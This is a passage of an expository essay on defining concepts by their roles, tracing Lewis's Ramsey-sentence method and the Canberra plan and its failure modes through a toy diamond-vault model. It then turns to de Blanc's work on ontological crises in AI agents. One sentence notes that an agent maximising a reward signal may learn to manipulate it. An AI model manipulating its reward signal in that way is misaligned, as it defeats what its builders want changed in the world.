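# Finding human concepts in learned models by the role they play: alignment proposals and their inherited problems

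## Defining a concept by the role it plays

A concept's role is the pattern of causes, effects and relations to other things by which people can pick out what the concept refers to. Before anyone knew what a gene consisted of, biologists identified it by its role, as whatever parents pass to their offspring that makes the offspring resemble them in some trait. Philosophers have studied definitions of this kind since Frank Ramsey's work in the 1920s. More recently, researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, have proposed several ways of using roles to look for human concepts inside a machine.

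The machine contains a learned model, a program whose inner workings come from training on data rather than from a programmer's design. Suppose engineers train one on camera footage and instrument readings from a vault until it predicts well what the camera will show next. To do this, the model infers quantities that it never receives as input, such as whether an object is outside the camera's view. These quantities are called latent variables. A model's ontology is the set of things, states and variables it uses to describe the world. Training shapes the ontology only as far as this helps prediction, and it does not label the variables.

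Now suppose a person asks whether the diamond is still in the vault. (SmartVault, a well-known thought experiment from 2021, also uses a diamond in a vault.) The model very probably contains the answer, since it could hardly predict the footage otherwise, but no part of it is labeled "diamond". Ontology identification is the problem of finding the part that corresponds to the human concept. The role-based approach is to describe what a diamond does, in words people already understand, and then search the model for whatever plays that role.

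### Lewis's method

The philosopher David Lewis worked out the standard version of this procedure. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (Lewis, 1970) covers the new words that scientific theories introduce, such as "phlogiston" or "electron". *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) extends the procedure to everyday words for mental states, such as "pain" and "belief". Neither paper concerns machine learning. The vault example that follows is invented to illustrate the steps.

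Defining a concept by its role begins with platitudes, the ordinary statements about the concept that together describe that role. Lewis wanted to collect every platitude about how sensory stimuli cause mental states, how those states cause one another and how they cause behaviour. He included only platitudes that are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them and knows that everyone else knows them. Three platitudes are enough for the diamond.

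- **Glint.** While the lamp switch is on, the diamond's being on its plinth causes a glint in the camera image; without the diamond there is no glint.
- **Weight.** The diamond's being on the plinth causes the scale underneath to read ten grams; without the diamond the scale reads zero.
- **Staying put.** The diamond stays on the plinth, whatever anyone does to the lamp switch, until a mechanical arm clears the plinth while the door is open.

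Whether these count as platitudes depends on how strictly the term is defined. *Platitudes and Metaphysics* (Nolan, 2009) describes a spectrum of definitions, from one that includes every sentence we accept about the subject to one that includes only what a person must believe to be competent with the word. The claim about weight would fail the strict definition, because a person can understand "diamond" without knowing about a scale in a particular vault. A search of a learned model needs the looser definition, because the strict one leaves very little for a variable to match.

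We next divide the vocabulary of the three platitudes. "Diamond" is the term to define, and all the other words are anchor terms, whose meanings we take as fixed: "camera", "glint", "scale", "switch", "arm", "door", and also "causes". Lewis called anchor terms O-terms and the terms to define T-terms. He insisted that the O stood for "old" or "original", not "observational". Any word counts as an anchor if we understood it before the new theory came along, even if we could not analyse it. Lewis added in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* that anyone who allowed only observation words as anchors should expect trouble, because several different things might then fit the theory equally well.

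Join the platitudes into one long sentence and write it

T[t]

where t is the term to define and T[ ] is all the rest, made up of anchor terms and logic. Lewis called this sentence the postulate of the theory. Replace t by a variable x and the result, T[x], is a condition that a thing may or may not meet. A thing that meets it is a realizer of the role. Putting an existential quantifier in front gives the Ramsey sentence:

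∃x T[x]

The symbol ∃x means "there is at least one x such that". For the vault, the Ramsey sentence is true if something makes the camera show a glint under the lamp, makes the scale read ten grams and stays put until the arm removes it. The Ramsey sentence omits the word "diamond" but yields the same predictions, because any sentence in the old vocabulary that follows from the postulate also follows from the Ramsey sentence.

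What has gone is any account of what "diamond" names. Rudolf Carnap supplied one with the conditional ∃x T[x] ⊃ T[t], where ⊃ means "if … then": if anything fits the role, "diamond" names something that fits it. Lewis objected that when two things fit, Carnap's conditional leaves the term naming one of them with no way to tell which. He held that a theorist who introduces a name takes it for granted that exactly one thing fits, and he built this into the theory:

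∃₁x T[x], which abbreviates ∃y∀x(T[x] ≡ y = x)

Here ∀x means "for every x" and ≡ means "exactly when", so the formula is true if there is some y such that a thing meets the condition exactly when it is y. The definition of the term is then

t = ιx T[x]

with ι (the Greek iota) for "the one and only". A diamond, for the purposes of this vault, is the one and only thing that meets T. If nothing does, or if two things do, the early papers have the term naming nothing. Lewis compared the two cases to "the moon of Venus" (there is none) and "the moon of Mars" (there are two). Neither phrase is meaningless, because we know what each would have named had the planets been otherwise.

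Most concepts come in groups, and the method defines a whole group at once. Lewis's example is a detective who explains a murder to the company in the drawing room by telling a long story about X, Y and Z: X was once the victim's business partner, Y set a bomb in the attic, Z received a lead pipe in the billiard room. The listeners have never met these names before. All they know of X is what X did, partly to Y and Z, who are just as unknown. Still, if the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, the listeners have no choice but to conclude that X is Plum. For n terms, the definition of the first one, τ₁, reads

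τ₁ = ιy₁ ∃y₂…yₙ ∀x₁…xₙ (T[x₁…xₙ] ≡ (y₁ = x₁ & … & yₙ = xₙ))

In words, τ₁ names the first member of the only sequence of n things that satisfies the story. Each of the other terms is defined by the same formula, with the iota moved to that term's place in the sequence. X can be defined partly through Y, and Y partly through X, without circularity because the formula contains neither name.

### Searching a toy model

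Let the learned model of the vault have three inputs: S is 1 when the lamp switch is on, K is 1 when the door is open, and A is 1 when the arm clears the plinth. It predicts two outputs, the glint G (1 or 0) and the scale reading W in grams. Four unlabeled variables, each 0 or 1, lie between the inputs and outputs. The outputs depend on two of them, with G = h₂ and W = 10 × h₃.

| Variable | How the model computes it | Glint | Weight | Staying put |
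|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | equals S | fails | fails | fails |
| h₂ | h₁ × h₃ | holds | fails | fails |
| h₃ | keeps its last value; drops to 0 if A and K are both 1 | holds | holds | holds |
| h₄ | equals K | fails | fails | fails |

The only other plausible candidate is h₂. It always agrees with h₃ while the switch is on, so someone who tested the model only with the lamp lit could not tell them apart. When the switch is off and the diamond is in place, h₂ falls to 0 but the predicted scale reading stays at ten grams. So h₂ corresponds to a visible glint, and h₃ to the diamond being on the plinth.

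Lewis stressed that we deduce an identification of this sort rather than adopt it to make our theory tidier. That the diamond is what h₃ stands for follows from the definition plus what we found in the model. He distinguished two premises that can support such a deduction. The weak premise, T[r], is that some independently described thing r meets the condition. It yields t = r only if we also accept the original theory, including its assumption that the role has a single occupant. The strong premise, ∀x(T[x] ≡ x = r), is that r and nothing else meets the condition, and it yields t = r on its own.

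Testing h₃ alone would have established the weak premise, but establishing the strong one required the whole table, which has three more rows. Nobody can fill in the whole table for a network with billions of internal numbers, because any combination of those numbers is also a candidate. A researcher who finds one good fit therefore still needs some other reason to think it is the only one.

### When nothing fits exactly

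Taken literally, the definition fails if any detail of the story is wrong. If the detective says Y was in the attic at 11:17 but the true time was 11:37, the story is true of nobody, and X, Y and Z name no one. Lewis thought this was clearly wrong. In his view, the names should go to the people who come closest to fitting the story, provided they come close enough and no other group comes equally close. He called such a group a near-realization, and said the notion is hard to analyse but easy to understand.

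For everyday concepts he put the tolerance into the postulate itself. The platitudes go in as a cluster, by which he meant a disjunction of all the conjunctions of most of them, so that a few can be false without harm. With three platitudes, "most" is two, and the postulate for the diamond becomes

(Glint & Weight) or (Glint & Staying put) or (Weight & Staying put)

Suppose the scale had been broken throughout training, so that the model always predicts a reading of zero. Weight is then false of every variable, so under the strict definition "diamond" corresponds to nothing in the model. Under the cluster definition it still corresponds to h₃, which satisfies Glint and Staying put, while no other variable satisfies more than one platitude.

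If the camera had been dead too, h₃ would satisfy only one of the three platitudes, Staying put. It would still be the nearest candidate, but Lewis gave no threshold for how near is near enough, and did not think there was a sharp one. His later paper *Reduction of Mind* (1994) treats it as indeterminate whether "dephlogisticated air", a term from the abandoned phlogiston theory of burning, refers to oxygen or to nothing. Lewis was still confident that ordinary words for mental states have referents that fit them well enough. In *Should a materialist believe in qualia?* (1995), he applied the same standard to a harder case, the felt qualities of experience. He argued that if materialism is true, nothing plays the role of qualia perfectly, but in all probability something plays it imperfectly.

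Counting platitudes is also cruder than philosophers' usual practice of giving some more weight than others. Nolan concedes that this weighting is "more of an art than a science". A reader who cares mostly about whether the diamond is still there would presumably give Staying put more weight than Glint, and would then prefer h₃ to h₂ even with no scale in the vault, though someone who cares only about the camera picture would have no reason to prefer h₃.

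Lewis later relaxed the other half of the strict definition. By 1994 he thought that when two things fill a role equally well, it may be better to say that the name is ambiguous between them than that it refers to nothing. The difference matters little for a word in a philosophy paper, but a question put to a machine using an ambiguous name may have two answers.

### The Canberra plan

Philosophers call the general procedure the Canberra plan because many of its practitioners worked at the Australian National University in Canberra. Its main proponents are Lewis and Frank Jackson. Jackson applied it to folk theories of any subject and allowed a role to include relations other than cause and effect. According to Nolan's (1996) notes to a mock creed he wrote for the group, the philosopher Huw Price coined the label as a critical comment, suggesting that the method was as artificial and lifeless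 as the city.

The plan has two stages. First, philosophers analyse the concept, which settles what would count as a belief, for example. They collect the platitudes about it and turn them into a role, often by using a Ramsey sentence, and they need no experiments to do this. Second, they consult the best available theory of the world to find out what, if anything, fills the role, which settles what beliefs are, or whether there are any. For colour, they consult optics and the psychology of vision; for belief, they will some day consult neuroscience.

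Nolan points out that the second stage helps only people who already have a theory of what the world contains, and that it cannot settle disagreements about those contents. Ontology identification has an easier start in this one respect, because the learned model takes the place of the theory, and the candidates are its variables, which can be inspected. Alignment researchers seldom cite Ramsey or Lewis when they begin such a search, so the similarity to the Canberra plan has to be shown for each proposal. The same is true of any claim that a proposal inherits one of the half-dozen problems philosophers have found with role definitions.

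### World role and computational role

Learned models add a complication that the detective story lacks, because both the thing represented and the internal state that represents it have roles. The diamond's world role is its role in the world as the model represents it, where it causes a glint on camera and makes the scale read ten grams. The internal state's computational role is its role in the model's own processing. Engineers study this role by overwriting the state and watching how the output changes. Some alignment proposals match concepts by world role, others by computational role, and a few switch between the two.

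In the toy model the roles coincide because the same equations describe the vault and specify the machine's computation, but the roles can differ in other networks. A network could make identical predictions while storing two numbers u = h₁ + h₃ and v = h₁ − h₃ in place of h₁ and h₃. With the switch on and the diamond present, u is 2 and v is 0. The network computes the scale reading as W = 5(u − v), which gives ten grams as before. An engineer who lowers u to 1 and leaves v alone gets a predicted reading of five grams, or half a diamond. To remove the diamond and keep the lamp lit, she has to set both numbers to 1. The combination (u − v)/2 has the computational role she is looking for, and neither u nor v has it alone. The diamond's world role is the same as before, since the vault that the network represents has not changed.

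Causation in a network can also run in the opposite direction from causation in the world. In the vault, the diamond causes the glint. In a network that works out the state of the vault from a camera image, the glint in the image causes the internal state for "diamond present" to switch on. An engineer who applied Glint word for word to the internal states would look for a state that causes the input image, and there is none. She has to restate the platitude first, perhaps as the claim that overwriting the state from "present" to "absent" removes the glint from the next image the network predicts. This restatement is reasonable, but it isn't part of what ordinary speakers know about diamonds, and a different engineer might restate the platitude differently.

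Lewis comes closest to a computational role in an example from *How to Define Theoretical Terms*. A theory describes a machine by laws of the form "when the machine is in state τᵢ, a given input sends it into state τⱼ and produces a given output". Somebody who later learns how the mechanism works, in terms of moving parts, currents and voltages, can identify which physical states obey the laws. If their account is complete, they can also show that no other set of states does. The platitudes in this example are already about the machine's inputs, outputs and internal states, so they don't need to be restated in those terms, as platitudes about diamonds would.

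Defining a concept by its role also leaves open what kind of state fills that role. Lewis allowed that different neural states might fill the role of pain in different species, or even in different people. Two networks trained on the same vault may likewise use quite different internal states to represent the diamond. This is much of the method's appeal for alignment, since a definition in human vocabulary does not depend on how a future model is built. But it also means that the search must start over with each new model.

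Lewis considered how a thing in the world and the inner state it causes might be defined together. The sensation of red could be defined as the state that red things tend to cause, and red as the property that tends to cause that sensation. He thought both definitions could be correct, even though nobody could learn both words from this circle alone. In *Reduction of Mind*, he proposed that the colour and the sensation jointly occupy one complex role, and that the colour's tendency to cause the sensation is only part of that role. In the vault example, the diamond and the network's internal state for it are a similar pair. An engineer could define the two jointly, but only by using terms outside the pair that she already understood, such as "camera", "scale" and "switch".

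## How role definitions fail, and the repairs philosophers offered

In 1927 the philosopher Bertrand Russell tried to describe the unperceived physical world without anchor terms for anything in it. Within a year the mathematician Max Newman showed that the description gave almost no information about that world. The problem he identified is the oldest of six failures of role definitions.

### Gerrymandered realizers

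Russell held in *The Analysis of Matter* that we know the qualities of our own experiences, but only the structure of whatever causes them. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, explained structure with a map that has a dot for each person in a group and a line between any two people who know each other. The map has the same structure as the group, although its dots and lines are nothing like people and their relationships.

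Russell's claim then comes to this: some relation R, about which we know nothing else, gives the unperceived world a certain structure. Newman replied that the same is true of any collection with the right number of members. Take a teaspoon, the Moon and Lake Geneva, and suppose the structure we want is a chain, in which one thing bears R to another, which bears R to the last. We can define R simply by listing pairs:

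R = {(teaspoon, Moon), (Moon, Lake Geneva)}

The three things now form a chain, but they could be given any other structure in the same way. Three things make nine ordered pairs (counting each thing paired with itself), so there are 2⁹ = 512 ways to choose which pairs a relation holds between. These 512 include every structure a two-place relation can have on three things. Someone who learns that some relation or other arranges these things in a chain has therefore learned only how many things there are.

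A gerrymandered realizer is an artificial candidate like this R, and we can construct one to fit almost any role. This is a serious problem for a Ramsey sentence, the statement that something fits the role, when the only anchor terms are words for observable things. Suppose we can imagine a world where the theory is true, which matches ours in every observable respect and has as many unobservable things. We can pair its unobservable things with ours in any order, then let each theoretical relation hold between things in our world whenever it holds between their partners in the imaginary one. Every sentence of the theory is then true of our world. So the Ramsey sentence is true as long as the observable predictions are right and there are enough things, and it implies nothing else about what we cannot observe.

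The toy model of the vault shows how this affects a search. Suppose the engineer no longer treats "causes" as an anchor, and asks only for a variable that bears some relation to the glint and to the ten-gram reading. The variable h₄, which only copies whether the door is open, then qualifies, because the relation can be the set {(h₄, glint), (h₄, ten-gram reading)}. It would not qualify if the relation had to be causation.

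Newman considered whether Russell could exclude mere lists of pairs by limiting R to "real" relations. He called a relation "fictitious" if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. But a relation can be real and still trivial. If a structure links one event to each of three others, and we have named the first event a and the others α, β and γ, then the real relation "has a name from a different alphabet" produces that structure. Russell would have to exclude this relation as unimportant, but he had allowed himself no knowledge of these relations by which to judge their importance. Newman concluded that Russell had to admit direct knowledge of at least one relation between unperceived events, perhaps "causal proximity". He added that this gave up much of what had made the theory attractive, since a critic could now ask why we do not know other things directly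 too.

Half a century later Hilary Putnam applied similar reasoning to the whole of language. His permutation argument shuffles what our words ordinarily refer to. For example, "diamond" could refer to the camera, "camera" to the plinth and "plinth" to the diamond. "Is on" would then hold between two things exactly when the thing the first replaced is on the thing the second replaced. Under this scheme "the diamond is on the plinth" is about the camera and the diamond, yet it is true in the same circumstances as before. If we reinterpret every other predicate in the same way, no sentence changes its truth value, so we can never tell which interpretation is right by adding more true sentences.

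Putnam's model-theoretic argument goes further, implying that even mistaken theories are true. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, credits Newman with anticipating it and calls the mathematics it needs "pretty trivial". Any consistent theory is true of some possible arrangement of things, and any world with enough things in it contains a copy of that arrangement. So if the only rule for interpreting our words is to make our theory true, some interpretation will always succeed. Putnam inferred that a theory that passes every test we could make cannot be false. Lewis thought this incredible and looked for a further rule that would exclude most interpretations.

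One obvious repair is to add a causal rule that a word refers to whatever has the right causal connection to our use of it. Putnam answered that such a rule is just more theory, because we would have to state it in words, and we can reinterpret those words too. Lewis replied that an interpretation has to obey the rule itself, not just make our statement of the rule true, much as a speed limit applies even to a driver who misreads the sign. He conceded that nobody can win the argument against a sceptic who challenges every word of every answer, but he thought this was a fact about debating rather than about reference.

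Lewis preferred a rule, taken from G. H. Merrill, that concerns the things referred to. Most collections of things are miscellaneous, but a few are natural, meaning that their boundaries match real similarities and differences, and these make better referents. For Lewis, naturalness comes in degrees. Physics discovers the most natural properties, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in those terms. The class of cats is much less natural than those properties but far more natural than an arbitrary class of objects. The right interpretation best balances the naturalness of the referents against the truth of what we say. Once unnatural referents count against an interpretation, a theory can again be false.

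Putnam called this talk of elite classes "spooky" and said it conflicted with physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Lewis answered that physicists themselves claim to discover which properties are basic. A more practical difficulty is that nobody has written out a definition of "cat" in terms of mass and charge, so nobody can check that it is shorter than the definition of some contrived rival. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, examines several ways to make the idea more credible, including treating large-scale kinds as natural too. Schwarz (2019), in *Lewis on magnetism*, finds the theory unattractive and argues that it was never Lewis's considered view, though other scholars dispute that reading.

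In a learned model, which properties count as natural also depends on the starting vocabulary. The second vault network stores u = h₁ + h₃ and v = h₁ − h₃. If the simplest properties are the ones a network stores, then u and v are more natural there than the diamond variable h₃, which equals (u − v)/2. The first network stores h₃ directly, so there u is the compound. Lewis could appeal to physics to say which vocabulary is correct, but physics does not rank a network's coordinates. Some restriction is still needed, because a 2025 theorem shows that a similar freedom arises in neural networks when nothing limits how researchers map internal states to concepts.

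### Missing anchors

Lewis drew a second lesson from Putnam's argument by distinguishing two uses of role definitions. The local use adds a few new words to a language that already has meaning, while the global use tries to define every word at once. The local use works if the world contains things that fit the roles. The global use starts with only the meanings of logical words fixed, which is why a theory can so easily come out true. Lewis noted that Putnam never explained how even the logical words got their meaning.

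Having too few anchors is therefore a failure in its own right, and it is why contrived candidates are so easy to make. The local method avoids this failure by defining new terms with older words that already have meanings. It cannot explain where the older words got their meanings, which is why Lewis called it "disappointingly modest". Someone searching a learned model can accept this limit, because people already understand "camera" and "scale", but she still needs a place where those words connect to the model.

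In the vault, the engineer knows which input is the lamp switch and which output is the scale reading because she wired them up. Suppose she loses those labels but can still see which variables cause which. She can still single out h₃, since it is the only variable that keeps its last value and affects two outputs. But she can no longer tell that it has anything to do with a diamond. The same diagram would fit a door bolt that stays shut until someone operates two releases together, with a gauge that registers the bolt and an indicator that shows it when the power is on. Knowing what causes what is enough to find the variable, but she needs the labels "camera" and "scale" to know what it stands for.

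The repair is to add anchors, including some that aren't observational. A definition that can use "causes", "weighs" and "moves" can specify a role much more precisely than one that can only mention patches of light in a camera image. There is no general rule for how many anchors a definition needs.

### Mimics

Adding anchors does not help when the role fits the wrong thing. In the 1970s, Putnam and Saul Kripke described cases in which something fits everything speakers believe about a concept but is not what their word refers to.

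Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear, drinkable liquid in its lakes and rivers, which also falls as rain, is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before modern chemistry, no one on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam concluded that "water" on Earth referred to H₂O even then, so XYZ is not water even though it fits the whole role that people could have described.

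Kripke's examples concern names whose users are mistaken or ignorant about the person named. Many people know only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose a man called Schmidt had really proved it and Gödel had stolen the manuscript. Then Schmidt would fit the description, but people who say "Gödel" would still be talking about Gödel, and would be wrong about him. In cases of ignorance, a speaker knows only that Richard Feynman was a physicist, which is true of thousands of people, but still refers to Feynman when he uses the name.

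Both philosophers explained what a word refers to by its history. "Gödel" refers to Gödel because a chain of speakers leads back from us to him, and "water" refers to the stuff that our ancestors drank and named. Lewis accepted the cases but thought a role definition could handle them by including the word's history in the role, a view called causal descriptivism. On this view, a person who cannot tell beeches from elms can still mean by "beech" the kind of tree that is the source, in the right way, of her uses of "beech". According to Lewis, even Kripke grudgingly admitted that causal descriptivism works wherever a causal theory does, though Kripke doubted that anyone could state either kind of theory without circularity.

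A role of this sort must also include the speaker's position. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, consider a universe that contains both an H₂O planet and an XYZ planet. A complete physical description of that universe does not settle what "water" refers to, because it leaves open which planet we live on. They therefore add the speaker's position to the description.

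Suppose a thief replaces the diamond in the vault with a glass copy of the same weight. The copy satisfies Glint, Weight and Staying put, so h₃ in the toy model remains at 1. If the training footage contained no theft, h₃ matched the diamond's presence in every case anyone checked. We could add a platitude about origin, such as that the diamond is the stone the owner put there on the first day. This would show that h₃ is a mimic, but it wouldn't uncover a better variable, because the toy model has none that tracks which stone is which.

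The causal repair is also less convincing for moral concepts. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a Moral Twin Earth, whose people use "good" to praise and to guide choices much as we do, although a different property causes their use of the word. If causes fixed the reference, an Earthling and a Twin Earthling arguing about what is good would be talking about different things, as they would if they argued about "water" and one meant H₂O and the other XYZ. Horgan and Timmons thought the two speakers would really be disagreeing. *Good on Twin Earth* answers with a theory of moral kinds, modelled on natural kinds such as water. In this theory, what counts as good does not depend on people's beliefs, so people with very different moral views can still disagree about the same thing.

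### Rival realizers

Sometimes two candidates fit equally well and neither is artificial. Colours are the standard example. Lewis (1997), in *Naming the Colours*, returns to his circular pair of definitions, of red and of the experience of red, and looks for a way out of the circle. The usual cure is to define the two together, with variables in place of the names:

x is the surface property that typically causes y, and y is the inner state that x typically causes.

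The definition is no longer circular, but green and the experience of green now satisfy the condition just as well as red and the experience of red do.

Michael Smith called this the permutation problem in *The Moral Problem* (1994). One might hope to solve it with platitudes about how the colours relate to each other. *The inscrutability of colour similarity* (Davies 2014) lists the main relations. Some hues are unique, such as yellow, which has a shade with no trace of red or green. Others are binary, such as orange, which is always somewhat red and somewhat yellow. The unique hues form two opponent pairs, red with green and yellow with blue, whose members never combine in a binary hue.

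These relations have a symmetry. They still hold if we swap red with green, orange with yellow-green, and purple with blue-green. "Orange is a mixture of red and yellow" becomes "yellow-green is a mixture of green and yellow", which is also true, and red is still opposite green and yellow opposite blue. Any of the four unique hues can take red's place in the pattern. The opposite hue must then take green's place, which leaves two options for yellow's place and one for blue's. There are therefore 4 × 2 = 8 ways of assigning the hues to the roles, and only one is correct.

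One anchored example rules out most of the rival assignments. If ripe tomatoes are red, and we already understand "tomato", then red and green are settled, and the two remaining assignments differ only in swapping yellow and blue. "Lemons are yellow" rules out the last rival. Johnston, in *How To Speak of The Colors*, includes paradigm examples of this kind among the core beliefs about a colour. Finer facts about the colours, such as that the purest yellow is much lighter than the purest blue, can also rule out some rivals, but to use them in a search we need to know that they hold in the model too.

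Lewis's preference for natural properties does little to rule out rivals of this kind, since red and green are about equally natural. It also doesn't settle W. V. Quine's puzzle about whether a word refers to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits. Lewis admitted that the parts seem only slightly less natural than the rabbits, if at all. He also cited Hartry Field's example of "mass" as Newton used it. Relativity theory has one quantity that grows with a body's speed and another that does not, and each fits some of Newton's beliefs about mass. Lewis accepted that the word referred equally to both.

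### Disputed platitudes

Everything so far assumes that someone has written down the role correctly. In a 1999 paper, Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argued against the idea that we can do this by reflecting on our concepts. They denied that the truths of physics entail truths about water or life a priori, meaning in a way we could recognise without further experience. They also argued that science can explain water and life without such an entailment. If they are right, the first stage of the Canberra plan gives us less than its defenders suppose, and chemists discovered part of what we would call the meaning of "water".

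Chalmers and Jackson replied that a priori knowledge of this sort does not require a definition. Their example comes from Edmund Gettier. Smith believes, with good reason, that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones owns no Ford, but by chance Brown is in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, but almost everyone judges that it isn't knowledge. We can make this judgment just by understanding the word "know", although four decades of work had failed to produce an agreed definition of knowledge. Chalmers and Jackson think that most concepts are like this. A person who has the concept can say what it applies to in a scenario described in enough detail, and any definition is at best a summary of such verdicts.

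Some critics have not accepted the reply. Polger argues that the positive case for a priori explanations of this kind fails even for water. *Blocking the A Priori Passage* contends that the person making the judgment needs principles that connect physics with everyday things, and that Chalmers and Jackson cannot account for these principles without making their position trivial.

Even if this reply succeeds, it protects the concept by giving up the written list of platitudes that we planned to match against a learned model's variables. We are left with a competent judge and a supply of cases. An engineer can use these to keep only the candidates that agree with the judge, but she can test only a limited number of cases, and a mimic agrees with the judge on all of them.

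The judges may also disagree with each other. Robinson notes in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan* that the method depends on ordinary speakers speaking "as one", and that in ethics they plainly do not. One person understands doing right as treating life as sacrosanct, and another as maximising well-being and reducing suffering. If each concept comes with its own platitudes, the two may pick out different properties. Some common sayings also play no part in how people use the words they contain. For instance, people repeat bits of religion or popular science about the mind that never affect whom they call angry or bored.

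For ethics, Frank Jackson proposes using the platitudes that people would accept after all the debate and reflection they could manage, which he calls mature folk morality. Robinson points out that the debate might go badly and end in a bogus consensus. We would then need a standard for good debate, and some reason to think that ordinary speakers are already committed to it. Smith once assumed that he could analyse moral concepts as a representative member of the public, but in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) he allows that "folk moral thinking is more diverse than I imagined".

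### No realizer

Even when everyone agrees on the platitudes, there may be nothing that satisfies them. Eliminativists think this is true of many everyday concepts. Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that our ordinary theory of beliefs and desires is so mistaken that neuroscience will replace it, much as chemistry replaced the theory of phlogiston. Many people have held a similar view about colour since the seventeenth century. Allen (2007), in *The Mind-Independence of Colour*, describes the common assumption that science has found nothing to match our ordinary idea of colours as properties of objects, just like shape and size.

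Whether anything fits a role depends on which beliefs we use to define it. Johnston's list includes Revelation, the belief that a normal visual experience of canary yellow fully reveals the color's intrinsic nature. No property that we learn about from optics could satisfy this belief, since seeing the color does not teach anyone optics. Johnston describes Revelation as a controversial core belief. If we drop it, physical properties of surfaces become serious candidates for the role.

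Lewis set no general threshold for a near-realization, but he was more specific about what a candidate for colour must have. He allowed that a theory of colour might contradict some popular opinions, but he ruled out any theory in which colours do not exist, are undetectable, disappear in the dark, or change with every change in the light. He suggested that a book with a green cover will still look green when someone carries it from noon sunshine into a room with fluorescent lamps. It may not look green under a sodium vapour lamp, but Lewis was happy to call that an illusion caused by the light.

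This replaces a count of true platitudes with a division into those we can give up and those we cannot. But people can dispute the division just as they dispute the platitudes. An eliminativist and a defender of folk concepts might agree about what every neuron does and still disagree about whether there are beliefs, because they divide the platitudes differently.

A looser standard makes the search less likely to find nothing, but more likely to find more than one candidate. If the engineer accepts any variable that meets just one platitude, h₂ satisfies Glint and so qualifies alongside h₃. She then has two candidates for the diamond, which can differ when the lamp is off.

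The table gives a question for detecting each failure in a proposal, with the repair that answers it best.

| Failure | Diagnostic question | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gerrymandered realizers | If we may construct candidates freely, can we make one fit an unrelated role? | Admit only natural candidates, by a standard chosen beforehand |
| Missing anchors | Which words have a fixed meaning, and where do they attach to the model? | Add words understood beforehand, including "causes" |
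| Mimic | Is there an unchecked case in which the candidate and the concept come apart? | Add the word's causal history to the role |
| Rival realizers | Can we exchange two candidates and leave every platitude true? | Add an anchored example, or accept that the word is ambiguous |
| Disputed platitudes | Would competent speakers reject part of the role? | Rely on their judgments about cases |
| No realizer | Which platitudes are false of the best candidate? | Decide which ones are essential and tolerate failures of the rest |

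## 2011 to 2020: carrying goals over to a new world model

The engineer at the vault had to write down every platitude about the diamond. She could skip this step if she had an older model of the vault in terms she understood, because that model would already specify how each of its states behaves. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed such a procedure for an artificial agent that has to keep its goal when it replaces its model of the world. Pärnpuu (2016), in the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, credits him with being the first to define the problem.

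De Blanc assumed that an agent's goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to every state in the agent's ontology, with higher numbers for better states. Programmers can write such a function by hand if they understand the ontology. But if the agent learns enough to adopt a better ontology, the function may not be defined for the new states.

De Blanc's example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function depends on temperature, which depends on how atoms move. Then the agent adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The old utility function assigns no number to any state of the new model, so the agent cannot compare its options until it has translated the function. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

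A goal about the agent's own inputs would avoid the crisis, since the possible inputs are the same under any world model. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, has such a goal, which is to maximise a reward signal it receives as input. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about how it changes the world. The reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

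### A map between two models

De Blanc worked with finite state models, which have a finite number of hidden states that the agent never observes directly. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the new state produces a sensor reading. Both the move and the reading can be random. Two kinds of matrix specify the model completely. For each action x, a transition matrix Tˣ (x is a label, not an exponent) gives the probability of moving from any state (a column) to any other (a row). An output matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

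The old model is O₀ and the new one is O₁, and their matrices carry the same subscripts. The utility function U is defined only on the states of O₀. De Blanc looked for a map φ that takes each state of O₁ to a probability distribution over the states of O₀. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by their probabilities in that distribution. For example, if φ maps a new state to an old state with utility 1 with probability 0.7 and to one with utility 0 with probability 0.3, the new state has utility 0.7.

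He set three requirements for φ.

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models. The labels on the states are irrelevant.
2. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that their matrices become identical once we reorder the states, then φ should be an isomorphism, a one-to-one matching that makes them identical.
3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism.

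The third requirement matters most in practice. De Blanc argued that two models of the same reality should each resemble it, and therefore each other.

The first requirement makes this a role definition. De Blanc does not draw the comparison (the only work he cites is an introduction to AIXI by Hutter), but we can write an old model as a Ramsey sentence without changing its content: there are states x₁, x₂ and so on such that a certain action leads from x₁ to x₂, x₂ produces a certain reading, and so on for every entry in the matrices. The anchor terms are the actions and sensor readings, which de Blanc treated as fixed properties of the agent's body. He did not consider models that differ in them. The role is a world role, since the matrices describe how the world changes and what the agent observes, not how a computer calculates this.

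Few new models will fit an old one exactly, so de Blanc needed a measure of how close a fit is. He introduced a second map, from O₀ to O₁, and called it φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. With both maps, either model can simulate the other. To predict what action x does in the new model, one translates the current state into the old model with φ, applies the old transition matrix T₀ˣ, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. The combined map, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, should be close to the new transition matrix, T₁ˣ. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings, so A₀φ should be close to A₁. The same must hold in the other direction.

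The search then minimises

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

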